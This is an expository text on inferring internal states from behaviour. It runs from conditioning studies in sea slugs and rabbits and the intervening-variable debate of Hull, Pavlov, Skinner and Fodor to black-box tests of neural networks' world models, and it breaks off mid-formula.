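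This objection is convincing against specific theories of pictures and descriptions, but less so against the general point, because a theorist can always add detail to the descriptions until every picture has its own. The theorist then has to explain why a system that stores descriptions would record every location, and why it would change an angle in 90 small steps when it could write the new number. The slow change also had to be added to the description theory afterwards, although the picture theory had predicted it.

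Resource limits exclude more possibilities. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond and people can do many complicated tasks in about half a second. The brain therefore has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, which rules out any program that needs thousands of successive steps for those tasks, even if it gives the right answers. Similarly, someone who knew that the conditioning machine had room for only four connections could reject the second circuit without another experiment.

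### Conditioning in a sea slug and a rabbit

Two of the best-studied conditioned reflexes suggest that evolution has produced different wirings for similar behaviour. *Aplysia* is a large sea slug that draws in its gill and its siphon, a fleshy spout, when something touches it. In 1983 Thomas Carew, Robert Hawkins and Eric Kandel lightly touched each animal in two places, but followed only one of the touches with a shock to the tail. After a single pairing, the animals withdrew their siphons for longer in response to that touch than to the other, and the difference lasted more than 24 hours. In later experiments, the same group found that the animals learned best when the touch came half a second before the shock. The group found no learning when the gap was two seconds or more, or when the shock came before the touch.

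A cluster of about 24 sensory neurons serves the siphon's skin, and some of them connect directly to motor neurons that produce the withdrawal. Also in 1983, Hawkins and his colleagues made individual sensory neurons fire just before a tail shock. The shock strengthened these neurons' connections to a motor neuron more than those of neurons that had not just fired. Edgar Walters and John Byrne independently found a similar effect in neurons that serve the tail. Conditioning therefore works at least partly by changing a direct connection in the original reflex.

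Researchers at first thought this change occurred in the sensory neuron. In 1997 Geoffrey Murphy and David Glanzman prevented it by blocking either a type of receptor or a rise in calcium in the motor neuron. Igor Antonov, working with Hawkins and Kandel, reported in 2003 that conditioning needed changes in both neurons. It is still unclear how much of the behaviour these connections explain. Paul Illich and Walters found that these sensory neurons respond mainly to strong, potentially harmful pressure, so other, more sensitive cells probably carry much of the signal from a light touch.

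Rabbits are born with a reflex to blink at a puff of air. If a tone regularly starts a fraction of a second before the puff, the rabbit learns to blink at the tone, typically after a hundred or more pairings. In 1982 David McCormick, Richard Thompson and their colleagues reported that damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, abolished the learned blink on the same side as the damage, but the rabbits still blinked normally at the puff. Later work narrowed the essential area to part of the interpositus nucleus, a small group of cells deep in the cerebellum, where destroying about a cubic millimetre of tissue could be enough to abolish the learned blink.

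Critics suggested that the damage might stop rabbits from performing a learned blink without affecting the memory itself. David Krupa, Judith Thompson and Richard Thompson answered this in 1993 with muscimol, a drug that temporarily switches off brain tissue. When they switched off the interpositus region during six days of training, the rabbits did not blink at the tone. Once the drug wore off, the rabbits had to learn the blink from the beginning. When they instead switched off the red nucleus, which carries signals from the cerebellum towards the motor neurons, the rabbits also did not blink during training, but they blinked at the tone as soon as the drug wore off.

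This is the same test as holding S or B off in the two circuits. The red nucleus behaves like S, which passes on a response without taking part in the memory. The interpositus region behaves like B, since learning fails without it. The experiment does not show that the whole memory is in the interpositus nucleus, because learning could also fail if the drug cut off signals that another area needed.

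Researchers still disagree about how much of the memory is in that nucleus and how much is in the cerebellar cortex above it. For many years the leading explanation of learning in the cortex was that the connections onto its Purkinje cells weaken. But in 2011 Martijn Schonewille and colleagues found normal eyeblink learning in mice that lacked this kind of weakening. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues reported that a single Purkinje cell could learn when to pause its firing, even when they directly stimulated the fibres leading to it. This suggests that part of the memory for timing is inside the cell.

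In *Aplysia*, conditioning strengthens a route that the touch already used. In the rabbit, the tone acts through the cerebellum, while the puff can produce a blink through a shorter route in the brainstem. These routes join only near the motor neurons, so the rabbit resembles the separate-routes machine, in which disabling the signal's own line leaves the inborn response intact. An observer could draw the point U from Turchin's diagram for both animals, but in the rabbit U may correspond to little in the wiring before the final command to blink.

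The comparison is imperfect because the two animals' behaviour isn't identical. A light touch makes *Aplysia* withdraw slightly even before training, while a tone does not normally make an untrained rabbit blink. They also learn at very different speeds. Comparing rabbits with other rabbits is fairer. In 1990 James Moyer, Richard Deyo and John Disterhoft removed the hippocampus, a structure important for many kinds of memory, from rabbits and left a silent gap between the tone and the puff. The rabbits could still learn when the gap was 300 milliseconds, but not when it was 500. So the same learned blink can depend on different parts of the brain after a small change in timing.

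### States without a component of their own

Both of these research programmes looked for particular cells or regions, but a posited state need not correspond to one. In the first circuit for the conditioning machine, no single element represents "extinguished". An animal is in that state when K is on and P and S are off. In the second circuit, A is on only in the extinguished state. A search for an "extinction element" would therefore succeed only in the second circuit, although extinction is equally real in both.

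In other cases, no part of the system detects the state that an observer infers. Faith's *In Defence of Functional Analysis* repeats Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer that slows down disastrously when it has more than about 35 users. It slows down because it spends so much time switching between users that it has little left for their work, not because something inside counts the users and reduces the speed at 35. "Overloaded" is a valid set of states in Turchin's sense, and it predicts the slowdown, but no part of the computer detects it.

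Faith compares this to a ball that one force pushes north and another pushes west. Assuming a single force towards the north-west predicts the ball's movement exactly, but no such force acts on it separately from the other two. He concludes that observing the behaviour can't show whether a description corresponds to something in the mechanism, so an investigator has to examine the mechanism.

Even so, he thinks that learning and evolution tend to produce real functional units. For example, an animal may have to recognise a shape wherever it falls on the retina. A mechanism with a part that responds to the shape in any position would succeed, whereas one that stored a separate response for every image it had met would fail when the shape appeared somewhere new. Evolution can select for an animal's ability to find food in new conditions because it affects survival, but Hofstadter's slowdown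 was an accident that nobody selected for.

Faith's evidence includes a robot controlled by an artificial neural network. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved the network by repeatedly selecting versions that kept moving and avoided obstacles. The robot also had to return to a charging area, although they did not reward this directly. In the best version, the activity of one internal unit tracked the robot's distance from the charging area and peaked when the robot reached it. The example shows that selection can produce such a unit, but not how often it does.

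A functional unit can also be spread out. Faith notes that in very small animals, diffusion serves the function of lungs and a heart. He reports that when *Aplysia* withdraws its gill, up to 300 neurons are active besides the few directly involved, partly because touching the siphon also causes inking, posture changes and pumping movements. Jian-young Wu, Lawrence Cohen and Chun Falk found in 1994 that many of the same neurons were active during different gill movements, and suggested that one large network might produce them all. On that view, a group of neurons could act as a unit in one behaviour, while its neurons could have different roles in another, so an investigator has to specify the behaviour before looking for the parts that produce it.

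## When an intermediate state becomes an unfounded hypothesis

A state can be real without having its own part of the brain, so failing to find such a part does not refute the claim that the state exists. Psychologists needed another way to tell whether a term for an inner state only summarises behaviour or refers to something inside the animal. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) proposed separate names for the two cases. An intervening variable only summarises a relation between observed inputs and outputs, while a hypothetical construct refers to a supposed entity or process beyond that relation. Psychologists often used the two phrases interchangeably, which made it easy to introduce a term as a summary and end up defending the existence of an entity.

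### Resistance and the electron

Electrical resistance is an intervening variable. Saying that a wire has a resistance of 6 ohms means that 12 volts will drive 2 amperes through it, 24 volts will drive 4 amperes, and so on. Nobody who accepts those measurements can sensibly deny that the wire has that resistance. Physicists also use measurements to support their claims about electrons, but those claims go beyond the measurements because physicists think that electrons exist.

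MacCorquodale and Meehl give three tests for telling the two kinds of term apart, and a law about gases illustrates the tests. At constant temperature, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays the same. Physicists can derive this law from the hypothesis that a gas consists of tiny particles that bounce off the walls of their container.

The first test is whether a statement contains words that the observations don't define. Nobody can define "particle" in terms of pressure and volume, whereas a statement about resistance needs only volts and amperes. The second is whether the observed law is enough to make the statement true. If the particle hypothesis is right, the gas law must hold, but the law could also hold for some other reason. The last test is whether one can calculate the quantity just by grouping the terms of the law. Dividing volts by amperes gives the resistance, but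 no grouping of pressure and volume gives the speed of a particle. MacCorquodale and Meehl were less sure of this test than of the others, though they couldn't think of an exception.

### Hull's equation for habit strength

Their main example was habit strength, a quantity that Clark Hull used in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) to predict how strongly an animal responds after training. His equation for habit strength, H, was

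H = M × (1 − exp(−kw)) × exp(−jt) × exp(−ut′) × (1 − exp(−iN)),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Four of the letters stand for things an experimenter can measure:

- w is the amount of reward on each trial;
- t is the delay between the response and the reward;
- t′ is the interval between the signal and the response;
- N is the number of rewarded trials.

M is the greatest possible habit strength, and k, j, u and i are constants that the experimenter estimates from data. Each further increase in reward size or number of trials adds less habit strength, while longer delays reduce it. Hull took each of these relations from experiments that varied one factor and held the others constant, and he assumed that the factors multiply when they act together.

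Suppose M is 100 and an animal receives 2 grams of food on each of 30 trials, with t at 2 seconds and t′ at 0.5 seconds. Let k be 0.5, j 0.1, u 0.2 and i 0.05. The four factors are then 0.632, 0.819, 0.905 and 0.777, and habit strength is 36.4. If the size of the response is half the habit strength, the equation predicts a response of 18.2 units.

A theorist could group the same factors differently and give each group its own name. For example, MacCorquodale and Meehl suggest calling the last factor "cumulative reinforcement". The table shows four possible groupings.

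| Intervening variables | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Habit strength alone | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| A ceiling that depends on w, t and t′; cumulative reinforcement, which depends on N | 46.8 and 0.777 | 46.8 × 0.777 = 36.4 |
| A quantity that depends on w, t and N; a divisor that depends on t′ | 40.2 and 1.105 | 40.2 ÷ 1.105 = 36.4 |
| A gain that depends on w and N; a loss that depends on t and t′ | 49.1 and 0.741 | 49.1 × 0.741 = 36.4 |

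MacCorquodale and Meehl count 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables, one for each way of sorting four factors into groups (one way with a single group, seven with two groups, six with three and one with four). Every set predicts the same response for every combination of w, t, t′ and N, so no experiment could distinguish them, and a theorist can choose between them only for convenience.

The equation gives no more reason to believe in habit strength than in the divisor in the third row, even though habit strength sounds like a real condition that training produces in the animal and the divisor sounds like arithmetic. A theorist could just as well claim that the divisor stands for a fading trace in a circuit of nerve cells. In either case, the theorist has to add a statement that something exists. MacCorquodale and Meehl called this addition surplus meaning, a term they took from the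 philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

If habit strength has no surplus meaning, it exists only in the trivial sense that the law holds. If it also means a change in the nervous system, the theory could be false even if Hull's equation predicted every response exactly. Hull sometimes added such meaning himself. He defined a unit of inhibition entirely in terms of his other quantities, but in the accompanying text he described an inhibitory substance that the blood removes from the muscles.

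An intervening variable can still be wrong if it summarises several measures at once. Hull thought that a single quantity, reaction potential, determined how quickly an animal responds, how likely it is to respond and how long it keeps responding without a reward. If he was right, these three measures must rise and fall together, and an experiment could show that they don't. Holland and Straub found a mismatch of this kind in rats for the value of food.

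### Which kind of term U is

MacCorquodale and Meehl regard "state" as a non-committal word, since it implies only that a condition is internal. The fact that Turchin called U a state therefore does not by itself make U a hypothetical construct. Whether it is one depends on what else he meant, and the table applies MacCorquodale and Meehl's tests to five possible meanings.

| What U means | Could U be missing although food and whistle both produce saliva? | Kind of term |
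|---|---|---|
| Any state that follows food or whistle and leads to saliva | No | Intervening variable |
| A single class of equivalent histories | Yes, if later behaviour differs | Intervening variable |
| A state that both routes reach before the response | Yes | Hypothetical construct |
| A representation of the food | Yes | Hypothetical construct |
| A state of one part of the brain | Yes | Hypothetical construct |

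The diagram is free of hypotheses, as Turchin claimed, only under the first meaning. Behaviour can also settle whether U is a class of equivalent histories, and extinction shows that it isn't. The other three meanings use words such as "route" and "representation", which are not defined in terms of whistles and saliva. The separate-routes machine showed that claims using these words can be false even when the observed facts hold.

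A cautious psychologist could turn the fourth meaning back into an intervening variable by defining "U includes the food" to mean that revaluing the food changes the response to the whistle. Experiments often support that claim. But the psychologist then can't explain this effect by saying that U includes the food, because the phrase now means only that the effect occurs.

Turchin moved from the first meaning to the fourth without saying so. MacCorquodale and Meehl describe a more extreme case in psychoanalysis. Some writers introduced libido as a general name for a set of sexual needs, then later explained symptoms by saying that libido flows, builds up behind a dam or returns to its earlier channels.

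MacCorquodale and Meehl object that the theorists gave libido new properties without announcing them, and that the nervous system contains no pipes of fluid. They don't object to libido being unobservable. Turchin's addition is much easier to believe, since brains can clearly store information about food, but it still needed its own evidence.

### Pavlov's theory of the cortex

Pavlov inferred far more than Turchin did from similar evidence. He explained the rise and fall of salivation by two processes in the cerebral cortex, excitation and inhibition. He thought each process spread outwards from a point in the cortex ("irradiation") and then drew back towards it ("concentration").

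Some of Pavlov's evidence came from his co-worker Krasnogorsky, who attached several small devices along a dog's hind leg to touch its skin. The dog learned that a touch from most of them signalled food, but that a touch from the lowest did not. After a touch from the lowest device, the dog salivated less than usual at touches nearby, and this reduction was smaller for touches further up the leg. Since neighbouring areas of skin send signals to neighbouring areas of the cortex, Pavlov concluded that a wave of inhibition was moving across the cortex. But Krasnogorsky had recorded only where and when the dog was touched and how much it salivated. The results would be the same if some other process, in the cortex or elsewhere, made responses to similar touches affect each other.

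Fuentes (2003), in *Concerning the Madrid Lecture*, points out that Pavlov's terms for the cortex closely match his terms for behaviour. Excitation corresponds to strengthening a response with food, and inhibition to extinguishing it. Irradiation corresponds to generalisation, in which an animal responds to stimuli that resemble the trained one. Concentration corresponds to discrimination, in which the animal learns to tell them apart. Pavlov had hardly any opportunity to record the cortical processes separately, and it was mainly his followers who began to do so.

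Even so, Fuentes thinks physiologists should make such conjectures, because some unbroken nervous process must connect the stimulus to the response. He criticises Pavlov for thinking that describing such a process was enough to explain the behaviour.

*Reflex Theory, Cautionary Tale* collects several objections from Pavlov's contemporaries and later critics, many of which applied to reflex theories in general. In 1915, Theodore Hough complained that physiologists could trace the nerves into and out of the cortex but did not know what happened in between, and he doubted that anyone could be sure it was just a more complicated reflex. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein objected that even supposedly simple reflexes vary with posture and attention. In 1936, Frederik Buytendijk and Helmuth Plessner criticised Pavlov for his use of inhibition, because whenever a signal failed to produce the expected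 response, he could say that inhibition had blocked it, without any independent evidence.

This last criticism is partly unfair, since Pavlov had evidence from the recovery of extinguished responses. It supports inhibition as a summary of behaviour, but does not show what happens in the cortex.

Konorski, who had worked in Pavlov's laboratory, made a more damaging objection in 1948. He argued that waves spreading across the cortex did not fit what physiologists had learned about nerve cells and the junctions between them, and he explained Pavlov's results by the growth of new connections instead. Later experiments also weakened Pavlov's claim that conditioned reflexes depend on the cortex. In 1972 David Oakley and Steele Russell reported that rabbits could still learn to blink at a signal after losing most of the cerebral cortex.

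Theories that compared the brain to a computer eventually replaced the reflex theory, although it's unclear how much the critics contributed to this. Psychologists kept Pavlov's behavioural findings. They still study extinction, generalisation and discrimination, which they can describe without assuming waves in the cortex.

Pavlov thought his theory of the brain mattered, but Spence noted in his 1948 address that American psychologists never used their brain models. Hull wrote about nervous connections between receptors and effectors, and some of his opponents wrote about electrical fields in the brain, but neither side derived predictions from these ideas. Spence thought it was almost a waste of time to imagine brain processes without specifying how they depend on the experimental conditions and how they affect the response.

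### Skinner's case against inner states

B. F. Skinner, an American behaviourist, went further and asked whether psychologists needed to posit anything between stimulus and response. In *The Concept of the Reflex in the Description of Behavior* (1931), he defined a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus, S, and a response, R:

R = f(S)

The response sometimes changes when the stimulus doesn't. If an experimenter repeats a stimulus quickly, for example, the response becomes weaker. Skinner dealt with this by adding another variable:

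R = f(S, A)

Here A could be the time or the number of repetitions. A physiologist might say that the reflex was tired because some substance had run out at the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Skinner argued that everything known about the synapse came from observing reflexes, so the word "synapse" only restated the conditions under which stimulus and response were correlated. He was also wary of the phrase "reflex strength", because nobody had shown that the size of a response and the weakest stimulus that produces it change at the same rate.

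The synapse turned out to be a poor example for anyone who wants to avoid hypothetical constructs, because physiologists saw the gap between nerve cells with electron microscopes in the 1950s, and changes at synapses later helped to explain conditioning in *Aplysia*. Skinner had allowed for this possibility. He accepted that a physical and chemical account of the synapse would have a great advantage, because it would use concepts common to all the physical sciences.

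Two decades later, in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) objected to any explanation of behaviour by events at another level, which would need different terms and different measurements. He included nervous events, mental events, and events in what he called the Conceptual Nervous System, which theorists invent to explain behaviour without claiming that it is the actual nervous system. U belongs in this last group.

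Skinner argued that if a dog salivates because it expects food, someone still has to explain why it expects food, which is at least as hard as explaining why it salivates. This explanation may also lead researchers to believe wrongly that they understand the behaviour, so they stop looking for the conditions that control it.

One of his experiments shows what they might miss. A pigeon faced three keys in a row. The middle key was red or green, one side key was red and the other green, and the pigeon received food for pecking the side key that matched the middle one. All ten pigeons learned to do this when the middle key lit up first and they had to peck it to light the others. But when all three keys lit up together, the pigeons no longer chose correctly, because nothing made them look at the middle key before they chose. Someone who thought the pigeons had succeeded because they understood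 matching would have had little reason to expect this.

Skinner did not deny that inner events occur, or that other sciences could study them. He also had no objection to a formal theory that represents behavioural data in as few terms as possible, though he thought it was too early for one. The minimal machine is close to such a theory, since its states are only classes of histories.

Skinner's programme had trouble outside the laboratory. Keller and Marian Breland, two of his former assistants, tried to train many species of animals for commercial shows. They reported in 1961 that instinctive behaviour often interfered with the simple actions they were rewarding. Psychologists could still do without inner states by adding instincts to their behavioural laws, but the Brelands' report suggests that they would need many more laws than Skinner's experiments with rats and pigeons had led them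 to expect.

### When a construct is acceptable

MacCorquodale and Meehl had already defended hypothetical constructs against demands of this kind. Hull had written that a theorist can safely use an unobserved variable if it is firmly tied to observations on both sides. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought this was too strict as a general requirement, because it would exclude much of modern physics. It would also exclude one of Hull's own best ideas, the small anticipatory movements that Miller used to explain revaluation.

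MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed instead that theorists should state a construct's properties openly, and that these properties should be compatible with what is known at the next level down, which for psychology is the nervous system. They also held that a construct should be true and not merely useful, because a theorist who proposes one is claiming that something exists. They admitted that this is hard to judge while knowledge of physiology is incomplete. Even libido might correspond to some undiscovered nervous process with the right formal properties, although they thought it unlikely.

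One advantage of Skinner's approach is that no discovery about the brain could prove him wrong, because he assumed nothing about inner events. But for the same reason, his laws gave physiologists little idea of what to look for, and gave psychologists little reason to expect behaviour unlike any they had already recorded. For example, Kerfoot and colleagues' rats later gaped at a tone. A summary of their earlier responses to the tone would not have predicted this, but the hypothesis that the tone evoked the taste of sugar would have.

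This is also the best answer to Skinner's complaint about expectancy. Saying that "the rat expects sugar" is useful when the same expectation accounts for both licking before the illness and gaping after it. It would explain nothing if it only restated the fact that the rat licks at a tone. Even when it is useful, we still have to explain how the expectation forms.

### Finding the function and then the mechanism

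The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Explanations in Psychology*, accepted inner states but held that positing them is only half of an explanation. In the first phase, a psychologist works out which internal states an organism must pass through to behave as it does. The psychologist describes each state only by its role in producing behaviour, and the evidence for the states is that they are the simplest way to account for what the organism can do. Indefinitely many mechanisms could go through the same series of states, so in the second phase investigators find out which one the organism has. Fodor didn't require the first phase to finish before the second starts, and in practice researchers work on both together.

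He also thought that psychologists could not avoid functional descriptions by sticking to observable movements. A rat that has learned to press a bar may use either paw, and an experimenter counts both movements as the same response. A rat that has learned to run to the right in a maze may also swim to the right without further training, although its muscles work quite differently. To count these as the same behaviour, an experimenter has to ignore obvious differences in movement.

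The psychologist J. A. Deutsch thought psychologists could stop after the first phase. He described a learning machine in which an electrical selector arm came to rest in a new position when the machine learned. A relay or another switch would have done just as well, and no experiment on the machine's behaviour could show which one it contained. Deutsch concluded that the same applies to animals, so a psychologist doesn't need to know what kind of change in the nervous system stores what an animal learns.

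Fodor replied that this would leave the animal as one of the indefinitely many devices that fit the theory. More importantly, he thought a functional theory is wrong if the nervous system can't get into states that play the required roles, however well the theory predicts behaviour. A theorist who accepts this has to let discoveries about anatomy count against the theory, although they could not count against Turchin's diagram.

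It isn't always clear what such a discovery refutes. Some psychologists had posited fields in the brain to explain how animals perceive shapes. Karl Lashley and his colleagues placed strips of conducting metal in a chimpanzee's cortex, which should have disrupted any large electrical fields, but the chimpanzee could still recognise shapes. This was strong evidence against electrical fields on that scale. But a theorist who used "field" to mean only a pattern of interaction between parts of an image could keep the theory if the brain could produce that pattern another way.

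Fodor compared the two phases to two descriptions of an engine. A camshaft is a rotating shaft that opens the engine's valves, so in functional terms it is a valve lifter. An engineer can list the parts of a camshaft but not the parts of a valve lifter, because "valve lifter" names a function. For the same reason, Fodor denied that a psychological state such as a drive is made of nerve cells. Investigators can still ask how a particular animal's nervous system performs the function, just as they can ask how a particular engine opens its valves.

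### Whether functional explanations are unfinished

Fodor held that functional and mechanistic analysis were different kinds of explanation and that psychology needed both. In 2011 the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that the two analyses are the same kind of explanation. In their view, a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, a description of a mechanism that leaves out some of its structure. Researchers complete the explanation by identifying the parts, what each part does and how the parts are organised.

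Their main reason was that function and structure constrain each other. Engineers can make a valve lifter in several ways, but it has to be rigid enough to push a valve and move in time with the engine. Saying that an engine contains a valve lifter therefore implies something about the engine's structure. If no part of the engine meets these conditions, the functional description is false.

Daniel Weiskopf argued in the same year that some psychological models are good explanations without being sketches of mechanisms. A good explanation should show how behaviour would differ under other conditions, and a model can do this even if its elements don't correspond to separate parts of the brain. One of his examples was John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of how people recognise objects. The model groups an object's features using links that carry signals instantly. No nerve cell can do that,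 so Weiskopf did not think the links stood in for parts that neuroscientists would later discover.

Mark Povich replied in 2015 that Weiskopf's examples were mechanism sketches after all. Researchers can calculate how the quantities in a psychological model should change during a task, then use brain imaging to look for activity that changes in the same way. A good match would support Povich by suggesting that the model corresponds to something in the brain, but it would show only that the activity varies with the model's quantity. The activity might play no part in producing the behaviour.

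Other philosophers questioned the assumptions behind the dispute. Catherine Stinson argued in 2016 that the divisions in psychological models often don't match those in the nervous system, so researchers can't simply add neural details to a finished psychological outline. Lawrence Shapiro defended the independence of functional explanation in 2017 without relying on the familiar point that many mechanisms can perform the same function.

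In the five-state conditioning machine, the functional explanation, a table of states, accounts for the difference between extinguished and naive animals whichever circuit they contain, and a list of connections would add little. But only the structural explanation, which describes the circuit, can explain why holding one element off during training prevents learning in one animal and not in another.

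Piccinini and Craver could object that the table only describes the behaviour compactly and doesn't explain the difference. This is a fair objection to any account whose states are intervening variables. It doesn't apply to a functional account, in which the animal actually passes through certain steps, for instance a representation of the food after the whistle and then a command to salivate. Those steps are hypothetical constructs, so investigators need evidence that they occur.

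## What a neural network's outputs reveal about its internal states

Most people who use a large neural network have only black-box access to it, but they have two advantages over Pavlov. They can restart the network as often as they like, which gives them the endless supply of identical subjects that animal researchers lack. And the network's output is often a long list of numbers, such as a probability for every possible next word, which carries far more information than Pavlov's saliva measurements.

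### Testing a network for equivalent histories

A sequence model is a network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models do this with pieces of text, and most use a design called the transformer. If a finite-state machine generated the sequences, an investigator can check whether the model treats two sequences alike when they leave the machine in the same state, and differently when they don't.

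In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this test on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a compass direction for every move. Two partial routes are equivalent if they have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, because the same moves are then possible. The machine behind the routes therefore has about 21 million states, one for each pair of intersection and destination.

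Each transformer was trained on one of three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, or random walks. All the models looked very good on ordinary tests. For new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99% of their routes were drivable, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The next direction to which each model gave the highest probability was almost always legal.

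Making legal next moves is weak evidence that a network tracks the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions may also allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal hundreds of turns later. Similarly, a single whistle could not distinguish a dog that was never conditioned from one whose conditioned response had been extinguished.

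So the researchers compared longer continuations. They counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every step a probability above 1%. For pairs of partial routes that reached the same state, they checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. For pairs that reached different states, they took the continuations that were valid from one state but not the other on the real map, and compared them with those the model accepted after one route but not the other. A perfect model would score 1 in every column of the table.

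| Training routes | Next direction legal | Same state treated alike | Real differences that the model found | Model's differences that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Shortest paths, street lengths varied | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The model trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it also treated half of the pairs of equivalent states as different. Angluin's learner instead starts by treating some different states as equivalent.

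These scores are strict, because a pair of equivalent routes fails completely if the model accepts even one continuation after only one of them. Expecting a model trained on shortest paths to accept every legal detour is also a little unfair, since its training data didn't include them. But neither point explains why that model treated equivalent routes differently nine times out of ten, because the shortest way to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached its current position.

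The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map had to include streets whose directions contradicted their labels, and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

### What happens after a detour

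The mistakes made routes fail more often when the researchers forced detours. At each move, there was a fixed chance that they would replace the model's chosen direction with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Without detours, 99% of routes from the shortest-path model were valid. This fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, to 8% with a 10% chance, and to zero with a 50% chance.

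The training routes in this set averaged about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, roughly two-thirds of routes that long would have none. The model's 69% is very close to this figure, so it seems to have rarely recovered from even one detour.

The model trained on random walks was much more robust, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when half of all moves were detours and 74% of the time when three-quarters were. Random walks reach and leave the same intersection in many ways, so a model can predict them well only by using the current position. A model predicting shortest paths can rely more on what typical routes look like.

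The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games usually treated two openings as different even when they led to the same board, and it failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. A model trained on artificial games did well on both tests. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, solved every puzzle with a full set of clues, but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

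These tests require the true machine for comparison. A poor score shows that the model's states do not match those of the street map, but it does not show what the model's states are.

### What a model assumes when it learns a new task

A model can also predict well without distinguishing the states that matter for other tasks. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and could predict where a planet would be without saying what moved it. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between the sun and the planet,

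F = GMm / r²,

where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applied to problems that had nothing to do with orbits.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They give a trained network a few examples of a new task, then examine its answers to other inputs. The examples don't determine those answers, so they depend on what the network tends to assume, which researchers call its inductive bias.

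In the simplest case, with a finite number of states, the researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on some labelled histories, and see which labels it predicts for others. They repeat this many times with new random labels. In the conditioning machine, for example, two pairings lead to the conditioned state, and so does a whistle alone followed by two pairings. A network with the right assumptions would give these histories the same label every time, even if it had seen a label for only one of them. It should also often give different labels to a conditioned history and an extinguished one. This second check is needed to rule out a network that gives every history the same label, which would pass the first.

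For the orbit experiment, the researchers simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer on their coordinates. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet, but it predicted the force elsewhere poorly. They used a program to search for a formula that fitted those predictions. The formula did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of separate rules of thumb.

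Their results for Othello suggest how this can happen. The networks tended to treat two boards alike if both had the same legal next moves. That is enough to predict a legal next move, but it ignores differences between the boards that affect which moves are legal later.

This method works however a network stores a state, because it tests only whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike. But the extra training changes the weights, so the experiment measures what the network learns easily and may miss some of the information its activations already contain. For example, the activations could contain the information needed to calculate the force, but in a form the network doesn't learn to use from a few examples.

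It's also unclear how far the result applies to other networks. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, even with 20 billion items of training data, and that its cause remained unknown. The paper examines whether inductive biases, the assumptions built into a network, explain the failure. If they do, a transformer with different biases might learn something closer to Newton's law from the same orbits.

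### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

These tests check whether the network's behaviour fits a known environment. If the network is an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach a goal), an experimenter can sometimes do the reverse and recover the environment from the agent's choices. As in revaluation, the experimenter changes the agent's goal and observes how it responds.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this into an algorithm. Suppose a robot works in a building with a door that sticks. Each time the robot pushes the door, it opens with probability p, which the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter offers the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

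- press a red button first, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times;
- press a blue button first, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first button press is final, so its choice is a bet on how often the door will open. The experimenter records only which button the robot chooses, then repeats the offer with a different k.

If p is 0.3, the number of openings follows a binomial distribution with an average of 30. The table shows the chance of success for each button at several values of k.

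| k | Red succeeds (at most k openings) | Blue succeeds (more than k openings) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Blue |
| 28 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Blue |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Red |
| 31 | 0.63 | 0.37 | Red |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Red |

A robot that always makes the better choice switches from blue to red at k = 30. Dividing 30 by the 100 tries gives 0.3, the probability that the door opens. (The published algorithm first subtracts a half from k, which gives 0.295.) The experimenter can find this switch in about seven questions by repeatedly halving the range of k. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state produces a complete table of transition probabilities, which someone could use to simulate the building.

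The robot doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its chance of success is always at least, say, 80% of the best possible chance. At k = 29, it may choose red, since red's 0.46 chance is 86% of blue's 0.54, and at k = 30 it may choose blue. But it must choose blue at 28 and red at 31, because at those values the worse button has only about 60% of the better one's chance. Its first red choice therefore comes at 29, 30 or 31, so the estimate is between 0.29 and 0.31.

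### The theorem and its conditions

Richens and colleagues prove that the method works for any agent that meets their conditions, whatever its design or training. The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must be able to see which one it is in. Transition probabilities must stay the same over time, every state must be reachable from every other, and there must be at least two actions. The agent must be deterministic. Its chance of achieving a goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ, a number from 0 to 1, is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

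With N tries, the error in the estimate p̂ is then at most

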